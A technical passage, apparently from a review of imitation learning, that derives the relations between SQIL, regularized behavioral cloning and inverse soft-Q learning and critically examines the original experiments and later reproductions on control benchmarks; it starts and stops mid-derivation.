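What remains is the bracket V(s_t) − γV(s_(t+1)), summed along the demonstration. With γ = 1, every soft value between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum collapses to V(s_0) − V(s_T). If V(s_T) is zero and all n demonstrations begin in the same state, the complete result is

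ℓ_RBC = λ_demo · B(D_demo, 1/(2λ_demo)) + λ_samp · B(D_samp, 0) + n·V(s_0) + constant

When λ_demo = 1/2, the first two terms equal SQIL's loss up to an overall factor and the choice of λ_samp. Reddy and colleagues state the result for gradients, as a proportionality in which V(s_0) has a weight of one, but the algebra also holds for the losses.

### The conditions, and discounts below one

The derivation used three conditions: a common start state, a soft value of zero at the end, and a discount of one.

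The derivation assumes a common start state only for convenience. If the demonstrations start in different states, n·V(s_0) becomes the sum of the soft values of their start states.

Reddy and colleagues justify V(s_T) = 0 by saying that s_T is absorbing, but this is more a convention than a consequence of absorption. An agent that stays in one state forever but still chooses between two actions collects up to log 2 of entropy per step, so the state's soft value can be nonzero. A network that receives s_T as input won't necessarily output zero either, so the program has to set V(s_T) to zero, as SQIL does. If a time limit cuts an episode short, s_T is an ordinary state, and −V(s_T) stays in the loss.

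A discount of one is harder to accept. The proof that each reward has exactly one soft Q-function needs γ below one, and without a discount the soft value can be infinite in a task that need not end. Yet if we keep the sum as it is and choose a lower discount, the soft values no longer cancel:

Σ_t [ V(s_t) − γV(s_(t+1)) ] = V(s_0) + (1 − γ) · [ V(s_1) + … + V(s_(T−1)) ] − γV(s_T)

Each leftover term is small, but a long demonstration has many of them. With γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps, the later states have a combined weight of about 10, compared with 1 for the start state. The loss then resembles one for an agent that could begin an episode in any demonstrated state.

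Weighting step t by γ^t restores the cancellation:

Σ_t γ^t [ V(s_t) − γV(s_(t+1)) ] = V(s_0) − γ^T V(s_T)

Garg and colleagues prove more generally that the mean of V(s) − γV(s′) over a policy's normalized discounted occupancy measure is 1 − γ times the mean soft value of the start states. V does not have to be the value function of the policy that collected the data. This matters here because the expert produced the demonstrations, while V comes from the agent's network.

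So the derivation works for any discount below one, as long as the BC loss and the penalty on the demonstrations are both weighted by γ^t. If only the BC loss were weighted, completing the square would give a reward of γ^t/(2λ_demo), which shrinks along the demonstration. SQIL samples the demonstration buffer uniformly, without these weights. With γ = 0.99, the weighted loss would count the transition at step 300 only about 5 percent as much as the one at the start.

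### What SQIL loses by dropping V(s_0)

Even if all the conditions hold, SQIL omits n·V(s_0), which changes the solution. If Q is a table, the derivative of V(s_0) with respect to Q(s_0,a) is the probability π(a|s_0). These probabilities can't all be zero because they sum to one. Therefore, wherever the gradient of SQIL's loss is zero, the gradient of the RBC loss with the same weights is nonzero, so the two losses never have the same minimizer.

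Slightly raising the implied reward of one state-action pair raises the omitted term, V(s_0), in proportion to how often the agent's policy is expected to visit that pair when starting from s_0. It also lowers the −e_t terms from the BC loss in proportion to how often the expert visited the pair. RBC therefore balances expert visits against agent visits, and the two effects cancel where the agent already behaves like the expert. The inverse soft-Q objective relies on the same balance. SQIL keeps the expert's side of this balance but replaces the agent's side with the squared errors in the agent buffer, which pull implied rewards toward zero but, in the tabular case, never below it.

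A one-step task makes the difference concrete. The agent chooses left or right and the episode ends. The expert always goes left, and the agent buffer contains each action equally often. Let both penalty weights be one half, and average the loss within each buffer. SQIL then minimizes

½(Q_left − 1)² + ½(½Q_left² + ½Q_right²)

The RBC loss has the same agent term, but its demonstration term is V − Q_left + ½Q_left². Setting the derivatives to zero gives these solutions:

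| Loss | Q(left) | Q(right) | Probability of left |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQIL | 0.67 | 0 | 0.66 |
| RBC | 0.20 | −0.61 | 0.69 |

SQIL and RBC produce similar policies but different Q-values, and the implied reward for going right is negative only under RBC. The losses differ more when the agent buffer is empty. RBC then lowers Q(right) without limit, as BC would, while SQIL sets Q(left) to one and leaves Q(right) at its initial value.

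Garg and colleagues found that penalizing V(s_0) directly made the network overfit the start states. They instead applied the telescoping in reverse, replacing V(s_0) with the average of V(s) − γV(s′) over stored transitions, and training became more stable.

### Targets that stay fixed during an update

The derivation also assumes that training differentiates the whole squared error, including the soft value of the next state. Standard Q-learning holds that value fixed during each update. Reddy and colleagues recommend SQIL because it needs only small changes to standard Q-learning.

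The effect is easy to calculate. With the target held fixed, the gradient of SQIL's loss for one demonstrated transition is

2λ_demo ( e_t − 1/(2λ_demo) ) ∇Q(s_t,a_t) = 2λ_demo e_t ∇Q(s_t,a_t) − ∇Q(s_t,a_t)

If we treat the penalty in RBC the same way, its gradient is

2λ_demo e_t ∇Q(s_t,a_t) − ∇Q(s_t,a_t) + ∇V(s_t)

When the target is held fixed, the gradients of SQIL and regularized behavioral cloning differ by ∇V(s_t) at every demonstrated state, whatever the discount. SQIL therefore omits 1,000 terms for a demonstration of 1,000 steps. When training differentiates the whole error, the gradient through the target supplies these terms for all states after the first, so SQIL omits only one.

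These terms matter because V(s_t) is the part of the BC loss that lowers the Q-values of actions other than the demonstrated one. The usual implementation of SQIL lacks that part, so only the agent's own transitions can correct an overestimate for one of those actions.

Reddy and colleagues attribute RBC's weaker results in their lunar-lander test to the penalty on V(s_0), but the SQIL and RBC losses may differ in other ways unless all the conditions of the derivation hold.

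### Random transitions

The algebra above works for any sampled next states, so the relation between the two sample losses still holds when transitions are random. However, neither loss then penalizes the implied reward itself, because that reward depends on the average over all possible next states.

Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state with a soft value of 0 or one with a soft value of 10, without discounting. A Q-value of 5 then implies a reward of zero, but each observed transition gives an error of 5 or −5, so the squared penalty is 25. This penalty equals the variance of the next state's soft value, which is the excess that Kang identified.

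Piot and colleagues noticed the corresponding problem with the absolute value, which in this example would be 5 instead of zero. They used Jensen's inequality to show that, with enough data, the sampled penalty is at least as large as the true one, so a small sampled penalty guarantees a small true penalty. They concluded that their criterion is merely stronger. That is correct, but a Q-function with the right implied reward can still incur a large sampled penalty where outcomes are uncertain. The fixed target of standard Q-learning keeps the variance from affecting each update, and in this respect it improves on the loss in the derivation.

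### The penalty weight as a temperature

In the derivation, the expert's reward is 1/(2λ_demo), so the number one has no special status. A heavier penalty means a smaller reward, and a smaller reward at a fixed temperature means a more random agent. Consider again a single choice between the expert's action and one alternative with a reward of zero, leaving out the agent's own copies of the expert's action:

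| λ_demo | Reward for the expert's action | Probability of choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 52.5% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 73.1% |
| 0.05 | 10 | 99.995% |

In the last line of their derivation, Reddy and colleagues replace 1/(2λ_demo) with one under a proportionality sign. This rescales the reward, which is not equivalent to rescaling the loss because the soft value does not scale in proportion to the Q-values. The replacement is exact only if λ_demo is one half or the temperature changes as well. If users fix the reward at one and then tune the temperature, they are in effect choosing how heavily RBC penalizes implied rewards.

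The RBC loss in the main text of the SQIL paper has one weight for both buffers, which corresponds to λ_samp = 1 in SQIL. Reddy and colleagues chose much smaller values of λ_samp for the racing and lunar-landing games. These values correspond to an RBC loss that penalizes the agent's transitions far less than the expert's.

### Equivalent, similar or a special case

Reddy and colleagues introduce the result by calling SQIL "equivalent" to a regularized form of BC, but after the derivation they say that it solves a similar optimization problem. "Similar" is more accurate. Under the stated conditions, the RBC loss equals SQIL's loss plus a multiple of V(s_0) and a constant, so the two losses have different minimizers. SQIL is also not a special case of RBC, since no choice of λ_demo and λ_samp removes V(s_0). The relation is even looser with a discount below one, uniform sampling and fixed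 targets.

The distinction between SQIL and RBC gets lost in later work. *Extrinsicaly Rewarded Soft Q Imitation Learning with Discriminator* (2024) describes SQIL as the BC loss regularized by the squared soft Bellman error, which is RBC. A programmer who followed that description would include a log-likelihood term that SQIL does not have, and that term would directly lower the Q-values of actions the demonstrator did not take.

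The derivation shows where SQIL's two rewards come from. The reward of one combines BC's pressure toward the demonstrated action with a penalty on implied rewards, and the reward of zero comes from the penalty alone. The derivation does not show that the resulting agent imitates the expert well. The paper gives no such guarantee even for the RBC loss, and Reddy and colleagues say they have not proved that SQIL matches the expert's occupancy measure, even with unlimited demonstrations.

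### Deriving the reward from a cloned policy

Watson, Huang and Heess (2023), in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, take the same identity in a different direction. Instead of building BC into the loss, they run BC first and then ask for which reward the cloned policy would be optimal. At a temperature of one, substituting Q(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) into the implied reward gives

R_Q(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

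The last two terms are the expected version of the bracket that telescopes in the SQIL derivation. Here they can go at once, because adding or removing a term of the form V(s) − γE[V(s′)] never changes the optimal policy. Reddy and colleagues, by contrast, drop V(s_0) from a loss, which does change the solution. Watson and colleagues are left with what they call the coherent reward,

r(s,a) = α [ log π_BC(a|s) − log p(a|s) ]

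where π_BC is the cloned policy, p is a uniform policy and α is a temperature. Their method, coherent soft imitation learning (CSIL), fixes this reward and then improves the policy by reinforcement learning.

At the junction where the expert turns left nine times in ten, with α = 1, turning left has a reward of log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59, and turning right has a reward of log(0.1/0.5), or about −1.61. In states unlike those in the demonstrations, the cloned policy should be uniform, so every action has a reward of zero. Watson and colleagues describe the reward as non-negative for demonstrated actions, negative for other actions in demonstrated states, and zero elsewhere. This is slightly idealized, since turning right is also a demonstrated action but has a negative reward. The sign depends on whether the expert takes an action more often than a uniformly random policy would. Unlike SQIL,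 CSIL gives the agent and the expert the same reward for the same action, and it penalizes wrong actions in familiar states before the agent tries them.

Reinforcement learning must then run at a temperature β below α. At β = α, the cloned policy is already optimal and every state has a soft value of zero when we measure entropy relative to the uniform policy, so an agent in an unfamiliar state has no reason to return to a familiar one. With β = 0.5, the agent has an incentive to return, because the choice at the junction alone is worth about 0.25 while a choice in an unfamiliar state is still worth nothing. Watson and colleagues also prove a link between their method and regularized BC, but their regularizer keeps the distribution over the policy's weights close to a prior rather than penalizing implied rewards.

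The method depends on the cloned policy becoming uniform away from the data, which policies built from ordinary networks don't do. In continuous control, they tend to collapse to the limits of the action range in unfamiliar states, which would produce large spurious rewards. Watson and colleagues use a wide final layer with a periodic activation function to bring the policy closer to uniform in those states. They also found that fine-tuning with the uniform policy as the reference made the agent's policy diverge, so they penalize departures from the cloned policy instead.

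Coherent Soft Imitation Learning tests its method, CSIL, on a small task with known dynamics, one start state and one goal, training in calm conditions and then adding a random wind. BC's score fell to 0.002, while CSIL reached 0.044 and the expert 0.052. The cloned reward evidently contained enough information for the agent to learn to recover, although the cloned policy could not recover on its own. CSIL also learned some complex control tasks from a single demonstration, even though the cloned policy was ineffective. But on an image-based assembly task where BC failed despite plentiful demonstrations, CSIL failed too.

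Watson and colleagues call SQIL's reward a "heuristic proxy", which seems fair for SQIL as people run it, given how many terms separate it from the loss in the derivation. In practice, CSIL has the advantage that it can start from a competent policy without immediately degrading it. SQIL's updates would start changing a cloned Q-function at once, because it is generally not the soft Q-function for rewards of one and zero. In *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026) applied CSIL to pi-0.5, a large pretrained robot-control model. They froze the model and averaged its actions with those of a small trainable policy. The combination succeeded at least 90 percent of the time on five of six simulated manipulation tasks, and did no worse than pi-0.5 alone on any of them. The coherent reward worked poorly when the small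 policy learned only corrections to pi-0.5. Scherer and colleagues attribute this to the corrections, which reflected the large model's fitting errors more than the expert's behavior and so made expert and non-expert actions hard to tell apart.

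## What the original experiments and ablations measured

The derivation from behavioral cloning (BC) does not guarantee that SQIL reproduces the expert, so the original case for the method relied on experiments. Reddy and colleagues compared SQIL with BC and GAIL on seven simulated tasks. In two of them, Car Racing and Lunar Lander, they also moved the agent's starting point away from the expert's. Most of the evidence that SQIL can recover from unfamiliar states comes from those two tests.

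### Car Racing with a rotated start

In Car Racing, the agent steers a car around a track using only images. The 20 demonstrations came from a publicly available pretrained driving policy, and all of them began with the car parallel to the track. For the shifted test, Reddy and colleagues started the car at 90 degrees to the track, an angle that no demonstration came near. The agent had to make a tight turn back onto the road before it could imitate the expert.

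They trained each method with three random seeds, meaning three independent runs, and averaged the reward over 100 episodes after training:

| Method | Rotated start | Usual start |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | −21 | −68 |
| BC | −45 | 698 |
| GAIL | −97 | −66 |
| SQIL | 375 | 704 |
| Expert | 480 | 704 |

From the usual start, BC did about as well as the expert, so compounding error was not a problem there. From the rotated start, BC tended to drive straight ahead into the grass. SQIL learned to cut across the grass, straighten up and continue along the track, and earned 78 percent of the expert's reward. It outscored BC by 420 points, and the standard error of its score was 19, so three seeds are enough to establish the gap.

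SQIL interacted with the environment from the rotated start throughout training, while BC trained only on the demonstrations. The experiment shows that SQIL can use this interaction to learn a maneuver that is in no demonstration. Reddy and colleagues present it as a test of generalization, but it doesn't test how a trained agent performs from a start that was absent from its training.

The comparison with GAIL is less informative. For the image-based tasks, Reddy and colleagues ran GAIL on the same Q-learning algorithm as SQIL, so that the two methods differed only in their rewards. But GAIL did no better than random actions, even from the usual start. They attribute this to the difficulty of training a discriminator on images, which is plausible. Because GAIL never learned to drive, the comparison doesn't show how a working version would have handled the rotation.

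### Atari games and simulated robots

The Atari experiments used Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders, again with 20 demonstrations and three seeds. The experts were deep Q-networks trained for the purpose. SQIL outperformed BC on all three games, as well as a version of GAIL corrected for a bias in how the original treats the end of an episode. The original GAIL did about as well as SQIL on Space Invaders and better on Breakout, where its bias rewards staying alive. The experiments used the default λ_samp of 1, so these results are the paper's best evidence that the simplest form of SQIL works with discrete actions.

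For continuous actions, Reddy and colleagues ran SQIL with soft actor-critic on Humanoid (17 joints) and HalfCheetah (six joints), two simulated robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. SQIL outperformed BC and roughly matched GAIL. This comparison is the weakest in the paper. The BC and GAIL scores came from OpenAI's published baseline results, not from new runs. GAIL also trained with TRPO, an on-policy algorithm, so a difference in score could come from either the learning algorithm or the reward. SQIL's score was its best average over any ten consecutive training episodes.

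### The Lunar Lander ablation

Lunar Lander is a small game in which the agent fires thrusters to set a spacecraft down on a pad. It gets a short list of numbers, such as position and speed, instead of an image. Reddy and colleagues used it to test why SQIL works, by changing one component at a time. They trained on 100 demonstrations with five seeds, and in the shifted condition the lander started from a position that the expert never visited. The scores are success rates:

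| Method | Shifted start | Usual start |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| BC | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| GAIL, corrected | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| GAIL, original | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| SQIL | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| SQIL without agent samples (λ_samp = 0) | 0.12 | 0.87 |
| SQIL with a discount of zero | 0.41 | 0.84 |
| SQIL with samples from a random policy | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| RBC | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| Expert | 0.93 | 0.89 |

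Every trained agent succeeded at least 82 percent of the time from the usual start, so the ablation is informative only for the shifted start.

Without agent samples, SQIL did hardly better than random actions, so a constant reward on the demonstrations is not enough by itself. Adding the agent's samples raised the success rate from 0.12 to 0.89, even though the full version of SQIL gave them a weight of only one millionth in this task. This small weight was probably enough because the demonstrations put almost no constraint on the Q-values in unfamiliar states, so even a very weak term can determine them.

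With a discount of zero, the agent still trained on its own transitions, but the targets no longer included the value of the next state. The target was one for demonstrated actions and zero for the agent's own, so the agent could not learn where its actions led. The success rate of 0.41 shows that agent samples do more than serve as negative examples. They do seem to help somewhat in that role, since 0.41 is far above BC's 0.07. This may be because BC extrapolates confidently to the wrong action in unfamiliar states, whereas targets of zero make the agent less certain there and give it some chance of returning to familiar ones.

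When a uniformly random policy supplied the extra samples, the agent learned about the dynamics mostly in states that random flying reaches. It succeeded 47 percent of the time, so it matters that the samples come from the agent itself. Piot and colleagues got large gains from random behavior in their highway task, where a random driver probably covered more of the relevant states than a random pilot does.

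The RBC result bears on the claim that SQIL is equivalent to regularized behavioral cloning. Reddy and colleagues expected the two to perform comparably, and they did from the usual start. From the shifted start, SQIL succeeded 89 percent of the time and RBC 66 percent, each with a standard error of 2 points. The gap is about eight times its own standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The two losses therefore differ in practice as well as algebraically, and the terms that SQIL leaves out hurt performance in this task.

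Reddy and colleagues attribute the gap to the penalty on V(s_0), which might be especially harmful here. The demonstrations begin at s_0, and a displaced lander may need to move toward similar states to reach the expert's path. Penalizing the soft value of s_0 makes those states less attractive. But the experiment can't separate this effect from the other differences between the two losses. The paper also lists a λ_samp for every task but no λ_demo for RBC, so a poorly chosen penalty weight could account for part of the gap.

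### Peak scores and tuned weights

The Lunar Lander scores are each method's best success rate over any 100 consecutive training episodes. Picking the best window inflates the score. Over 50 separate windows, an agent with a constant true success rate of 0.80 would typically record a best of about 0.88 by luck. Small differences in the table, such as SQIL's 0.88 against BC's 0.93 from the usual start, are therefore hard to interpret, but this inflation is too small to explain the difference between 0.89 and 0.07. A peak score also doesn't reflect later performance, so an agent that learned to land and then forgot would score as well as one that kept the skill.

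The error bars are also a problem. The paper bolds any score within one standard error of the expert's, and for the usual start it gives the expert's success rate as 0.89 ± 0.31. The 0.31 matches the standard deviation of a single landing, which either succeeds or fails, not the standard error of an average. By this criterion, a success rate of 0.58 would have counted as matching the expert.

Reddy and colleagues changed λ_samp from its default of 1 in only two tasks, setting it to 0.01 in Car Racing and one millionth in Lunar Lander. These are also the two tasks with a shifted start, so the paper has no shifted-start result at the default. When the agent visits a demonstrated pair as often as the expert did, the effective reward is 0.5 at the default and 0.999999 at the Lunar Lander setting. The ablation is therefore good evidence for the mechanism when the reward hardly decays, but it provides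 little evidence about the default setting, where decay might cause trouble.

Reddy and colleagues don't explain how they chose the weights. The natural way is to train agents with different weights and compare their true scores, but someone who uses imitation learning because the task has no reward may not have such scores.

The results for the original GAIL also deserve more attention, though they appear only in the paper's appendix. From the shifted start, it landed successfully 98 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent for SQIL. It did better because its reward is always negative, which encourages the agent to end the episode, and landing does that in this game. Reddy and colleagues call this an accidental advantage and use the corrected GAIL for their main comparison. That is fair as a test of the two ideas, but the original GAIL was still the better method for landing the spacecraft.

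### Reproductions and later standings

The most careful independent reimplementation of SQIL found for MuJoCo tasks is in *LS-IQ* (Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues, 2023). They rebuilt SQIL, GAIL and several other methods in one software framework and checked that their versions performed comparably to the originals. They compared the methods on six MuJoCo tasks, using 1 to 25 demonstrations and five seeds. Their own method, which also uses fixed rewards but changes how the Q-function learns from them, performed at least as well as SQIL.

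*RIZE* (2025) reused that code to test SQIL on four of the tasks with 3 and 10 demonstrations. RIZE, which adjusts its two reward targets during training instead of fixing them, outperformed SQIL in every comparison. On Humanoid, it was the only method to reach the expert's level, and SQIL failed. This seems at odds with the original finding that SQIL matched GAIL on Humanoid, but matching GAIL is easier than matching the expert, and the two studies used different experts. The main comparison in *RIZE* uses the top quarter of episode returns, so it too reports peak performance. In *IL-SOAR* (2025), methods with an added exploration bonus reliably outperformed SQIL and GAIL with 16 demonstrations, most clearly on the harder tasks, Ant and Humanoid.

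*Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning* (Gavenski and Rodrigues, 2025) replaced learning with a simple lookup on the MuJoCo task Hopper: find the demonstrated state closest to the current one and repeat the expert's action. The lookup scored 3,530, while the expert scored 3,536. If a lookup is enough, a high score on such benchmarks is weak evidence that a method can recover from mistakes, and the rotated car and displaced lander were better tests than most of those that followed.

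Gavenski and Rodrigues built a harder benchmark out of small mazes, with separate sets for training, validation and testing. SQIL did worst of the six methods they compared, solving 4 percent of the training mazes, 1 percent of the validation mazes and none of the test mazes. The other five solved between 37 and 75 percent of the training mazes, but at most 5 percent of the test mazes. SQIL therefore failed at learning the training mazes, not just at generalizing from them. It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the method, because Gavenski and Rodrigues raised BC's success on the test mazes from 2 to 53 percent by training it for longer with a stronger image network, and they did not try the same with SQIL.

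Implementation quality is a general concern with these comparisons. According to its documentation, the widely available code library imitation implements SQIL with an ordinary deep Q-network, so the word "soft" in the name could mislead. An ordinary deep Q-network replaces the soft value with a plain maximum and has no entropy bonus. A study that uses this code therefore tests the constant rewards but not the algorithm in the derivation.

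SQIL also does badly when demonstrations are few and the task varies. *Generalize and Guide* tested ten methods on nine navigation and manipulation tasks in which objects or starting positions changed between episodes. SQIL averaged a 14.4 percent success rate, compared with 35.9 percent for GAIL, 40.7 percent for the best variant of BC and 81.2 percent for the paper's own method. SQIL came close to BC and GAIL only in a maze with a fixed layout, where all three succeeded a little over half the time. According to the paper, this is because an agent can return to the demonstrated states in a fixed maze, whereas in the other tasks those exact states may never recur. This fits the account of SQIL as spreading value backward from demonstrated states. With 200 demonstrations of the target task, BC, SQIL and GAIL averaged 70 percent across five tasks, compared with 85 percent for the paper's method.

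Some researchers apply the same rewards offline, where the agent learns only from a fixed dataset. *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations* (2025) collects published total scores for a standard set of simulated walking and running tasks. SQIL's total is 367, compared with 714.5 for the best method listed and 123.5 for IQ-Learn, which learns a soft Q-function without fixing the rewards. The totals come from studies with different demonstrations, so the ranking is rough. Offline training also leaves out new samples from the agent, which were essential in the Lunar Lander ablation.

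IQ-Learn also performed poorly in other studies. In *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025), it failed to beat BC on three of four MuJoCo tasks, and *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025) reports unstable training and a failure to replicate its published HalfCheetah score. In *RIZE*, however, it was the only competitive baseline. Since one method's results can vary this much between studies, SQIL's exact rank in any one of them is weak evidence of how it compares with other methods.

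SQIL has become a simple baseline that newer methods usually beat, and some recent comparisons omit it. For example, *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) compares its method with BC, IQ-Learn and four newer algorithms on eight control tasks, but not with SQIL.

Later work still uses SQIL's reward rule as a component. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, study experts who observe things the agent can't. In one task, a simulated four-legged robot crosses a maze in a wind that it cannot sense but that disturbs its compass. An ordinary imitator learns to associate compass readings with turns, so it steers into walls when the wind changes. Tagor and colleagues use a causal model of the task to remove misleading inputs like the compass, then train with SQIL's rewards of one and zero or with IQ-Learn's objective.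 These two methods performed best, averaging about 90 percent of the expert's success rate across the tasks. BC with the same correction fell from 89 percent of the expert's success rate in a medium maze to 71 percent in a large one, and GAIL fell from 85 to 13 percent.

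## SQIL as a form of inverse soft-Q learning

SQIL omits one term of the RBC loss, the soft value of the start state, V(s_0). Inverse soft-Q learning starts from a different problem, inferring a reward from behavior, but leads to the same RBC loss. It also shows that V(s_0) is equivalent to a negative reward on the agent's own transitions. With that reward included, SQIL's rewards of one and zero are much closer to an exact solution than the derivation from BC suggests.

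### The IQ-Learn objective

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward under which the expert does at least as well as anyone else. The obvious procedure is slow, because every candidate reward requires a new search for the best policy. Garg and colleagues avoid the inner search in their method, IQ-Learn. Each Q-function has exactly one implied reward R_Q, and the best policy for that reward is the Boltzmann policy of Q. One network therefore supplies both the reward and the policy, and training maximizes

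J(Q) = E_E[R_Q] − ( E_π[R_Q] + H(π) ) − ψ(R_Q)

Here E_E and E_π are averages over the normalized occupancy measures of the expert and the agent, π is the Boltzmann policy of Q, H(π) is its average entropy, and ψ is a penalty on large rewards. The bracketed term is the agent's soft return, which equals (1 − γ) times the mean soft value of the start states because π is the best policy for R_Q.

By the telescoping identity from the SQIL derivation, V(s) − γV(s′) has the same average, (1 − γ)E[V(s_0)], under the expert's occupancy measure. Substituting it for the agent's soft return gives

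E_E[R_Q] − E_E[V(s) − γV(s′)] = E_E[Q(s,a) − V(s)] = E_E[log π(a|s)]

Kang points out that without the penalty, IQ-Learn maximizes the likelihood of the expert's actions, which is behavioral cloning. Since behavioral cloning does not determine the reward, the choice among the many rewards that explain the expert equally well depends only on the penalty.

With a squared penalty on the expert's data, c·E_E[R_Q²], the offline problem is to minimize

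E_E[V(s) − Q(s,a)] + c · E_E[( Q(s,a) − γE[V(s′)] )²]

This is the BC loss plus the squared soft Bellman error with a reward of zero, which is RBC on demonstrations alone. Garg and colleagues note the similarity but say that the simplification does not apply online, where they estimate the V(s_0) term from a mixture of expert and agent transitions. With exact averages over occupancy measures, both versions are the same function of Q, so they differ only in the estimate, though this can still matter in practice. According to Al-Hafez and colleagues, the online estimate in effect treats every state the agent visits as a start state, which penalizes soft values in all of them.

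As in RBC, the penalty also links each action to the state it leads to. Garg and colleagues tested this on CartPole with one demonstration and no practice. When they removed the link by setting the discount to zero, training became unstable and the agent's score fell sharply.

They also compared learned rewards with the true rewards on the simulated robot Hopper. The correlation was 0.99 for IQ-Learn, 0.90 for GAIL and 0.72 for SQIL. By Kang's argument, even the 0.99 means only that the reward the penalty selects happened to resemble the true one on this task, not that IQ-Learn had identified the true reward.

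### Fixed rewards from a penalty on both kinds of data

The theory of IQ-Learn covers penalties on the expert's data only. In continuous control, Garg and colleagues also penalized rewards in the agent's states because this made training more stable. Al-Hafez and colleagues worked out what the change does. Let a fraction α of the penalty's data come from the expert and the rest from the agent:

ψ(R_Q) = c · ( α E_E[R_Q²] + (1 − α) E_π[R_Q²] )

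The objective now has a linear and a quadratic term for each kind of data:

E_E[ R_Q − αc R_Q² ] − E_π[ R_Q + (1 − α)c R_Q² ] − H(π)

Completing the square in each bracket and dividing by −c turns the maximization into the minimization of

α E_E[(R_Q − r_max)²] + (1 − α) E_π[(R_Q − r_min)²] + H(π)/c + constant

where

r_max = 1/(2αc) and r_min = −1/(2(1 − α)c)

Each squared bracket is a squared soft Bellman error with a constant reward. Apart from the entropy term, inverse soft-Q learning with this penalty is therefore a regression to one fixed reward for the expert and another for the agent. With equal shares of expert and agent data, these rewards are 1 and −1 when c = 1, and 0.5 and −0.5 when c = 2.

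This objective is the RBC loss with λ_demo = αc and λ_samp = (1 − α)c. If we keep V(s_0) and write it as the agent's soft return, it adds a term linear in the agent's reward. Completing the square then gives the agent a negative reward instead of zero.

With both penalty weights set to one, the full RBC loss gives rewards of 0.5 and −0.5, and dropping V(s_0) changes them to 0.5 and 0. This halves the gap between the rewards, which has about the same effect as doubling the temperature. SQIL's rewards of 1 and 0 differ by one, as they do under the full loss. SQIL therefore corresponds more closely to RBC with penalty weights of one than to RBC with the λ_demo of one half used in SQIL's derivation.

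### A chi-squared distance with an upper limit

The data in the penalty also determine which distance between expert and agent the method reduces. Write d_E and d_π for the frequencies of a state-action pair under the expert and the agent. If we hold the policy fixed, we can choose the best reward for each pair separately, by maximizing (d_E − d_π)R − c(αd_E + (1 − α)d_π)R². The solution is

R*(s,a) = (d_E − d_π) / ( 2c(αd_E + (1 − α)d_π) )

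This reward is positive for pairs that the agent visits less often than the expert and negative for pairs that it visits more often. It always lies between r_min and r_max. Substituting it back, with α = 0.5, leaves the policy to minimize χ²/c − H(π), where

χ² = ½ Σ (d_E − d_π)² / (d_E + d_π)

is the Pearson chi-squared divergence between the expert's distribution and an equal mixture of the expert's and the agent's. It is zero when the two behave identically and one when they have no state-action pair in common. (Al-Hafez and colleagues give an upper limit of one half in their main text, which fits their rescaled version of the divergence at c = 1.)

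Applying the penalty only to the expert's data instead gives the divergence Σ (d_E − d_π)²/d_E, which has no upper limit. Suppose that at a junction the expert turns right 0.1% of the time and the agent 50% of the time. Without the mixture, the divergence is about 249, and with c = 2 the best reward for turning right is about −125. With the mixture, the divergence is 0.33 and the reward is −0.50. A few rare actions can therefore dominate training under the original penalty, whereas the mixed penalty limits how much any single state-action pair can contribute.

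### Why SQIL's zero is not an obstacle

Al-Hafez and colleagues note the close relation to SQIL but call its rewards of one and zero "infeasible" in their setting for α < 1. Taken literally, this is correct, because r_min is negative for every finite c. Setting α = 1 doesn't produce SQIL's rewards either. The agent's squared term disappears, but its linear term remains, so the agent's transitions still push rewards down without a target of zero.

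In a task that never ends, however, only the gap between the rewards matters. Add a constant b to every reward and b/(1 − γ) to every Q-value. The soft values also rise by b/(1 − γ), so the soft Bellman error for any transition changes by

b/(1 − γ) − b − γb/(1 − γ) = 0

The shift doesn't change the squared error for any transition at any point in training. It doesn't change the policy either, because the Q-values of all actions in a state increase by the same amount. Each minimizer of one loss therefore corresponds to a minimizer of the other with the same policy. Kang uses the same kind of shift to show that the average size of the random shocks in a dynamic discrete choice model doesn't affect behavior.

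With α = 0.5 and c = 2, the fixed rewards are 0.5 and −0.5, which are SQIL's rewards lowered by 0.5. In the earlier two-state example, where the discount is 0.9, this lowers every Q-value by 5. The value of staying in A falls from 11.53 to 6.53 and the value of leaving from 9.84 to 4.84, so the agent still stays 84 percent of the time.

The argument also works when SQIL gives the two buffers different weights. Dividing its loss by 1 + λ_samp gives the demonstrations a share of α = 1/(1 + λ_samp). If we then choose c = 1/(2α(1 − α)), the fixed rewards are 1 − α and −α, again SQIL's pair with a constant subtracted. For the weights that Reddy and colleagues used, this gives:

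| λ_samp | α | c | Expert's reward | Agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 51 | 0.0099 | −0.99 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.999999 | 500,000 | 0.000001 | −0.999999 |

A small λ_samp thus corresponds to penalizing the expert's rewards heavily, which keeps them near zero, and giving a reward of almost −1 to behavior that only the agent shows. The last two rows use the weights from the racing and lunar-landing games. Episodes in those games can end, so the equivalence is not exact for those experiments.

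The argument fails when episodes terminate, because SQIL fixes the soft value after the last step at zero and it can't shift with the others. With a discount of 0.99, lowering the rewards by 0.5 lowers every other soft value by 50, which leaves a mismatch of 49.5 at the final transition. LS-IQ, the method that Al-Hafez and colleagues built on this analysis, gives the absorbing state its own value.

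The shift also makes a practical difference in tasks that never end. A network can easily represent the shift through the bias in its last layer, but its outputs usually start near zero, so training may take a different path to the same policy depending on how far the correct Q-values are from zero.

### Matching the effective reward

The correspondence extends to the reward that each pair ends up with. With λ_samp = 1, SQIL's effective reward for a pair is d_E/(d_E + d_π). The best reward under the mixed penalty with α = 0.5 and c = 2 is

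½ (d_E − d_π)/(d_E + d_π) = d_E/(d_E + d_π) − ½

so it equals the effective reward minus one half:

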